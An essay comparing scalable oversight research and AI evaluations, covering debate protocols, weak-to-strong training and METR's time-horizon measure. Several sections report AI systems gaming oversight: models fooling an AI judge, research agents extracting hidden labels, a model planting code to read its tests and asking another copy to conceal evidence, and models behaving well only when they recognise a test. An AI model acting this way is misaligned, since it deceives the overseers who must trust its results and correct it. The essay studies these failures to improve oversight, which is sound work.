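Developers want oversight mainly as a training signal, and a judge that works well in a single test may fail once a model has been trained against it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model's verdicts provide the reward. The team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions.

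In the baseline, the model earned reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short objection before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so if six votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In both versions, the team used the answer key only to measure accuracy, not to set rewards.

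The baseline model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline peaked at 72.6%, and a model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

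The method needed a good deal of adjustment. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because length swayed the judge, so the team limited critiques to 150 words. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and reported that critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections even as solvers improved. Kenton and colleagues attribute the conflicting results mainly to Wells and colleagues' easier problems, which the model could mostly solve before training. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both set-ups on the same problems.

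### An anomaly in the theory of debate

Irving and colleagues also gave debate a mathematical theory. One debater splits a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can judge what is left. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which had emerged in experiments. A dishonest debater can produce an argument whose error the opponent cannot efficiently find, even though the opponent knows the conclusion is false. Researchers had expected the honest side to win, so this was an anomaly in Kuhn's sense, and theorists have since focused much of their work on it.

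A 2024 protocol avoided the problem by giving up repeated splitting, but it worked for a more limited class of questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) restored the splitting and gave the debaters different jobs. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. The estimator therefore only has to give reasonable probabilities, not locate the error. An honest prover can win only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims don't change the conclusion.

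*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the protocol for the same class of questions. In its running example, Alice defends a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says that 66 support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, about one in four, of picking a false one. Ten runs of the debate would expose her about 95% of the time.

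If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false statement could reverse the majority, and ten runs would find it only about 18% of the time. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues proved that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while the 2025 protocol guaranteed only that an honest estimator had some winning reply to each dishonest strategy. They also proved that, up to a constant factor, no protocol can use fewer queries if it treats human judgement as a black box that only returns answers. All earlier theory of debate makes this assumption, so theorists now know they have to give it up to make further progress.

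This work is among the most clearly cumulative in alignment, but its community is small. Jonah Brown-Cohen helped write the protocols of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and also *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which shows how little of a debate a judge has to read to reach the right answer.

### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, as a future AI system might have to learn from people who know less than it does. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the standard experiment in 2023, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes its three steps:

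1. Train a small model on correct labels. Its score is the weak performance.
2. Train a large model on labels that the small model produces. Its score is the result.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 70%, and the ceiling is 80%, then PGR = (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. The strong model has closed half the gap between its teacher's score and the ceiling. The PGR would be 0 if the strong model only matched its teacher, 1 if it reached the ceiling despite its teacher's mistakes, and −0.25 if it scored 55%, which is worse than its teacher.

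Not everyone measures PGR from the same starting point, so results from different laboratories that look comparable may not be. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45% of the gap, which is (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6). Their "weak" score, 72.6%, comes from the model trained without debate. If they had used the judge's own score of 66.7% on the same problems, which is closer to Burns's definition, debate would have recovered about 76% of the gap and the baseline about 56%.

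Machine learning researchers took up the experiment quickly. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites more than a dozen follow-up papers, on subjects from image recognition to the mathematics of why the method works. Researchers have also found conditions under which it fails. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested it on images corrupted in 19 ways, and in 11 of them the strong model did worse than its weak teacher.

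### AI agents that optimise the measure

Because PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, AI agents can try to raise it without human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this task to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The weak and strong models were small Qwen models, trained to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

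The best idea also worked on other tasks, though less well on some. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's own summary, reports that the idea scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best idea scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. When the team adapted one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, performance improved by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues think they may have applied the method badly, since they tried only a simple version.

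The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others extracted the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But the researchers could recognise cheating because they understood the tasks and had the answers, which they would not have on the tasks scalable oversight is meant for.

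### How success depends on the capability gap

A method that works when the supervisor is slightly weaker may fail when the supervisor is much weaker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent who tries to defeat it. If the guard's rating in the game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the guard's chance of winning is:

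p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A player has a 50% chance of winning against an equally rated opponent, and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. But a 400-point gap in general ability may not produce the same gap in a particular game, so the team had language models play four games and measured how skill at each rises with general ability. In debate, more capable models won more often as judges but were no better at misleading the judge as debaters. In a game about hiding malicious functions in code, general ability helped attackers more than inspectors.

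The team used these trends to estimate how likely oversight is to succeed if each trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next supervisor. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each will both succeed only 64% of the time. Across a total gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. The estimates were lower for stronger systems.

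Engels and colleagues extrapolate from simple games and assume that debaters oppose each other, though advanced systems might collude. On one of the four question sets, debate also improved little as judges got better. The direction of their result agrees with *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which found larger gains when the weak and strong models were closer in size.

### Whether the results carry over

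The main doubt about all these experiments is whether their results apply to tasks where nobody has the answer. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that their results would transfer to tasks that a program can't check, but say they did not test this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains why transfer could fail. Much alignment research consists of tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A strong model may be able to disregard a teacher's random mistakes, but if the teacher always makes the same mistake, the model can learn it as part of the task. Without an answer key to reveal the mistake, the model would appear to have done well.

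Signs of the problem appear even in tasks with known answers. Debate helped less once judges could see the whole passage, weak-to-strong training often failed on corrupted images, and the agents' method did not clearly help a larger model. If results change this much when researchers alter the stand-in task, it is hard to be confident that they will hold for a task with no answer key.

Kenton and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because their training procedure never used the correct answers and a developer could run it unchanged on a task without known answers. But they set the rules of the debate while they could measure true accuracy, which that developer could not do. Anthropic replies that a weak-to-strong method that worked across many kinds of task could be used to train automated researchers to evaluate vaguer tasks, but its own test on Claude Sonnet 4 did not show that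 kind of generality.

The theory of debate is the best reason to expect transfer, because it doesn't require anyone to know the final answer. But it does require people to judge the smallest claims correctly. Other theorists have shown that consistent errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. They have suggested juries as a remedy, though a jury can't correct an error that all its members share. When Carro and colleagues tried weighted voting among several human judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no arrangement of AI judges significantly improved on the group's initial accuracy.

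In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the viability of scalable oversight a "key open question". He worries most about a growing gap in ability between supervisors and the AIs they supervise, and compares the supervisors to a huge team of average online gig workers trying to evaluate research in string theory. In an earlier version of the same essay series, he nevertheless judged many scalable oversight proposals much closer to executable than existing plans for ambitious interpretability. He meant that people know fairly concretely how they would carry out the oversight proposals, whereas plans to read and rewrite an AI system's motivations mostly rely on hoped-for breakthroughs. This is one person's impression, and the oversight proposals may not work even if people know how to carry them out.

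### Scalable oversight on the five markers

| Marker | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed problems | Strong | Researchers ask whether a weak supervisor can get good work from a stronger model, and name the same obstacles |
| Exemplars | Strong | Many groups repeat Burns's three steps or adapt earlier debate experiments |
| Shared instruments and standards | Strong for scoring, weak for relevance | Answer keys settle who was right, but there is no agreed test of whether a result applies without one |
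| Cumulative results | Strong in theory, partial in experiments | Each debate protocol improves on the last, while similar experiments still give conflicting results |
| Recognised anomalies | Strong | Researchers accept obfuscated arguments, judges that models learn to fool, and students worse than their teachers as failures to explain |

These scores are at least as high as interpretability's. Researchers also share their materials. Wen and colleagues released their test environment, datasets and baselines, and Carro and colleagues released their data and code. Some researchers work in both fields, including Joshua Engels and Subhash Kantamneni, who tested sparse autoencoders and worked on the Elo study.

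Research that mainly tries to raise a number may score higher on the markers than it should. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes "number-go-up" research, where people ask whether a metric improved, from what he calls normal science, where they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. He uses "normal science" in its everyday sense, not Kuhn's, but the distinction matters for Kuhn's puzzles too. A PGR of 0.97 is close to the maximum, yet Wen and colleagues still treat weak-to-strong supervision as unsolved. They share a way to measure progress but have not agreed on how to recognise a solution.

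The comparison supports the idea that checkable answers help produce normal science. Debate and iterated amplification began as proposals in 2018, and amplification could still be listed as preparadigmatic in 2022. Most of the shared measures and repeated experiments came after researchers adopted tasks with hidden answers. But language models that could argue and judge became available in the same years, which may explain the change equally well.

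Scalable oversight experiments usually have a clearer answer key than studies of what a language model's features mean, so checkable answers don't explain why interpretability has the stronger reputation. That reputation may be out of date, or it may reflect a difference in what researchers can check. Both agendas get their firmest answers from stand-ins, such as tiny networks in interpretability and questions with hidden answers in scalable oversight. Interpretability researchers can then test a claim on the model of interest by editing its activations and seeing whether the prediction holds. Scalable oversight researchers have no similar test when they move to a task that nobody can judge.

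## How evaluations compare

Evaluators test the same models that companies sell to the public. They can repeat a test as often as they can pay for it, and they report scores that any machine learning researcher can understand. If cheap experiments or a ready audience were enough to produce normal science, evaluations should resemble normal science at least as closely as interpretability does.

Evaluations have an audience. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley non-profit with about 30 staff, produces the field's best-known chart, which tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart obsessively, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the highest score.

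### How METR measures a time horizon

The chart plots each model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Collect self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
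2. Pay skilled people to attempt each task and time them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
3. Run the model on each task six times and record how often it succeeds.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. Find the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

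The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. Suppose h is two hours and β is 0.7. The model then has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task, an 80% chance for a half-hour task and a 20% chance for an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

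A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks varies. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed had about five years' relevant experience on average but no knowledge of the particular project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

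### A trend that others can re-estimate

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If T is the doubling time and h₀ is the horizon at the start, the horizon after time t is:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T)

METR estimates a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. That is a 5.3-fold increase, or 2.4 doublings, which gives a doubling time of a little under four months. METR's own estimates of the doubling time use many more models.

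In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170 (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models. The estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024. The new tasks lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the doubling time partly depends on which tasks evaluators choose.

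In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, re-estimated the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. That is close to METR's figure of 131 days (about 4.3 months) for the 50% horizon since 2023, and METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more robust because, in the formula, overestimating every human time by the same factor would make h₀ too high but leave T unchanged. An error that grows with the length of the task would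 change T, however, and ErnestScribbler could not rule this out because METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people.

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced this assumption with a flexible curve and used item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. For tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the 26 AIs hardly rose with human time. Outside that range, METR's assumption was roughly right. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This could explain part of the rapid progress in 2024, when the leading models were passing through the easier range.

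Outsiders can recalculate METR's time horizons and mostly confirm them. Kuhn considered this kind of refinement, such as measuring a physical constant more precisely, typical of normal science, and interpretability has no comparable number. But the re-estimates are less independent than they look, because most reuse METR's tasks and data. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page, which many forecasters could consult instead of METR's, takes its figures directly from METR. A better check is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which applied a similar method to other groups' benchmarks, including ones for self-driving and computer use. The horizons differed greatly between domains but grew in a similar way.

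Nobody has derived the doubling time from a theory of how models learn, so it is an unexplained regularity. The newspaper's comparison with Moore's law, the decades-long doubling in the number of components on a chip, is apt in this respect. Both trends depend on how much companies invest as well as on the technology, and either could end if that investment stopped.

### Running out of tasks and of human times

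Evaluators need tasks that the model fails in order to find where the curve crosses 50%. By early 2026 METR was running out of them. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. In March METR (2026) explained that its results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in how it fitted the curve had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

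Longer tasks would help, but someone has to time people doing them. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five, and the other 26 times are estimates. Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes on one of METR's programming tasks, which involves matching payments from different time zones and in different currencies.

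Having three people attempt each of the 26 untimed tasks would take at least 624 hours of skilled work, and failed attempts would add hours without producing completion times. The work also grows as models improve, because if the horizon doubles every four months, evaluators need tasks eight times as long after a year. The claim that evaluators benefit from easy experiments is therefore only partly true, since running the model takes little work but timing people takes a lot, whereas an interpretability researcher who patches an activation needs no human baseline.

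Where METR has human completion times, they come from few people. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the sample is so small and so biased towards the researchers' own peers that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many workers. METR also leaves failed attempts out of its averages, which makes a task look shorter if only the fastest people finish it. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, horizons rose by 28–47%. Witkin is right that the horizons are unreliable, but exaggerates in saying that the chart shows almost nothing, since the doubling time hardly changed in the reanalysis.

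### Cheating and faulty tests

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the result depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids as cheating. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. On one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. On another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

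| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of around four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Counting cheating as failure assumes Sol could not have completed the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes it could. Leaving those runs out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

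METR concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other models, partly because of other benchmark scores and partly because of the long-term trend. METR was therefore using the trend as an expectation for judging a doubtful measurement, much as Kuhn's scientists blame the instrument or the researcher before the theory. This is a sign of normal science, but if evaluators dismiss measurements that depart from the trend, the trend will look more reliable than it is.

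Faulty tests cause similar trouble without any cheating. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real programming problems. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the benchmark. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, since OpenAI chose the problems most likely to be faulty. The faulty tests made models' scores too low, but the audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would make their scores too high. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

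METR's tasks had similar faults. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed or changed 68 of its original 170 tasks, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or the task was easy to exploit. Evaluators evidently agree that such tasks are broken and are willing to repair them in public, but they often discover the faults only after people have relied on the scores for years.

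### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters most in tests of what a model tends to do, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will score well and may behave badly in real use. Suppose a model would misbehave in 8% of cases but recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in them. Evaluators would see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of runs, so they would most likely see none in 100 runs.

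METR read Sol's written reasoning and found that it often reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts to get another copy of Sol to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught such obvious misconduct, since this suggested that it would also catch worse. It added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sensible, but it means that even a low rate of misbehaviour can be bad news, as a high one can. Evaluators have no agreed rule for telling whether a model is behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour.

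Interpretability can help with this. In the Anthropic tests that Google DeepMind's team discussed, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers subtracted a multiple of a direction associated with being tested, v, from the model's activations, h:

h′ = h − αv

Here α sets the strength of the edit. Gurnee and colleagues' blackmail experiment, which also edited Sonnet 4.5's activations, had a similar result.

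These experiments show that the perfect score partly depended on the model recognising the test, which evaluators couldn't learn from behaviour alone. They don't show that Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave 8% of the time in real use. The edit may have removed only some of the awareness, or it may have encouraged misbehaviour directly, as Google DeepMind's team cautioned. Subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size would show how much misbehaviour comes from disturbing the network in general, but not whether v contains other concepts.

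An evaluator also needs the model's weights to do this. METR tested Sol through an API, which let it send prompts and read replies but not edit activations. OpenAI gave METR more than the public gets, including Sol's unedited reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards, but METR still had to rely on what the model wrote. So evaluators are starting to need interpretability's methods for the tests that matter most to alignment. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved closer to evaluation and now judges its methods by their scores on practical tasks.

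### Whether the tests measure what they claim to

A test is valid if it measures what people use it to measure. Someone could time every human perfectly, catch every cheat and still have a test that is a poor measure of how well AI does real work. Most of the recent criticism of METR's chart is about validity.

Witkin quotes several of METR's own caveats from the original paper about how its tasks are unrealistic: a computer scores them, they don't involve working with or against other agents, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Lee thinks this is a deeper problem than the lack of hard tasks, because people at work often have to decide what needs doing and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did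 it well.

METR tried to address this in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which was based on tests of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests but said researchers still had much more work to do.

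AI companies have begun to publish success rates on their own research tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used these rates to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, were 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google.

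The gap is real but probably smaller than these numbers suggest. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If experts are a full ten times faster, the remaining gap is about three or four times. Naam also compares an extrapolation with a measurement, and he had to adjust OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools.

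OpenAI's data support the trend better than Naam's title implies. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. At these success rates, the length of real tasks they could handle had more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had started giving them easier tasks. Naam reports much slower growth at 80% success, so the growth rate depends on how reliable the work has to be.

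The same data count against using length as the only measure of difficulty, which Marcus had called a flawed premise in 2025. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the software that runs finished models. How long a task takes a person leaves out much of what determines whether an agent can do it. Fithian proposes publishing each time horizon with diagnostic plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty for AI, which would at least let readers see where it predicts poorly.

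### Evaluations on the five markers

| Marker | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed problems | Strong | Supporters and critics both want tests that are longer, messier and harder to cheat |
| Exemplars | Strong | Other researchers reuse METR's procedure on new tasks and re-estimate its results |
| Shared instruments and standards | Strong for instruments, partial for scoring, weak for validity | Evaluators share software and data, but cheating can change a result 24-fold and there is no agreed test of whether a score predicts real work |
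| Cumulative results | Strong for time horizons, partial elsewhere | Later studies refine METR's estimates, while models outgrow other benchmarks or auditors find them faulty |
| Recognised anomalies | Strong | Evaluators report cheating, evaluation awareness and the gap between tests and real work as problems with their own methods |

Evaluations match interpretability on exemplars and anomalies and do better on agreed problems and cumulative results. Evaluation researchers share their instruments at least as widely as interpretability researchers do. METR publishes its analysis code, and in January it replaced its own testing software with Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Mature sciences routinely check a new instrument against the old one, and METR did this by running five models on both systems. It found mostly small differences, although GPT-4o and o3 did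 significantly better on the old system.

Evaluators reached this position mostly without looking inside the models, so full access to a network can't be necessary for the markers of normal science. They also borrowed methods from outside AI, such as item-response theory, which comes from exam design. METR introduced the time horizon in 2025, which fits the argument in the 2024 forum comment that much of alignment research had to wait for capable systems to study.

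Evaluations have a larger audience than interpretability, and researchers can repeat them on almost any model, but there is still no agreement on what the scores mean. The large audience may make agreement harder, because companies and investors have a stake in the results. For example, OpenAI's lawyers had the right to review METR's post on Sol before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response.

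Interpretability researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation, whereas evaluators can usually say what would settle a question about validity, such as a comparison with real work. However, the data they need are expensive or belong to the companies whose models they test. Evaluation awareness is an exception, because more data from ordinary tests won't show how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. Evaluators need to know what is happening inside the network more for this question than for any other.
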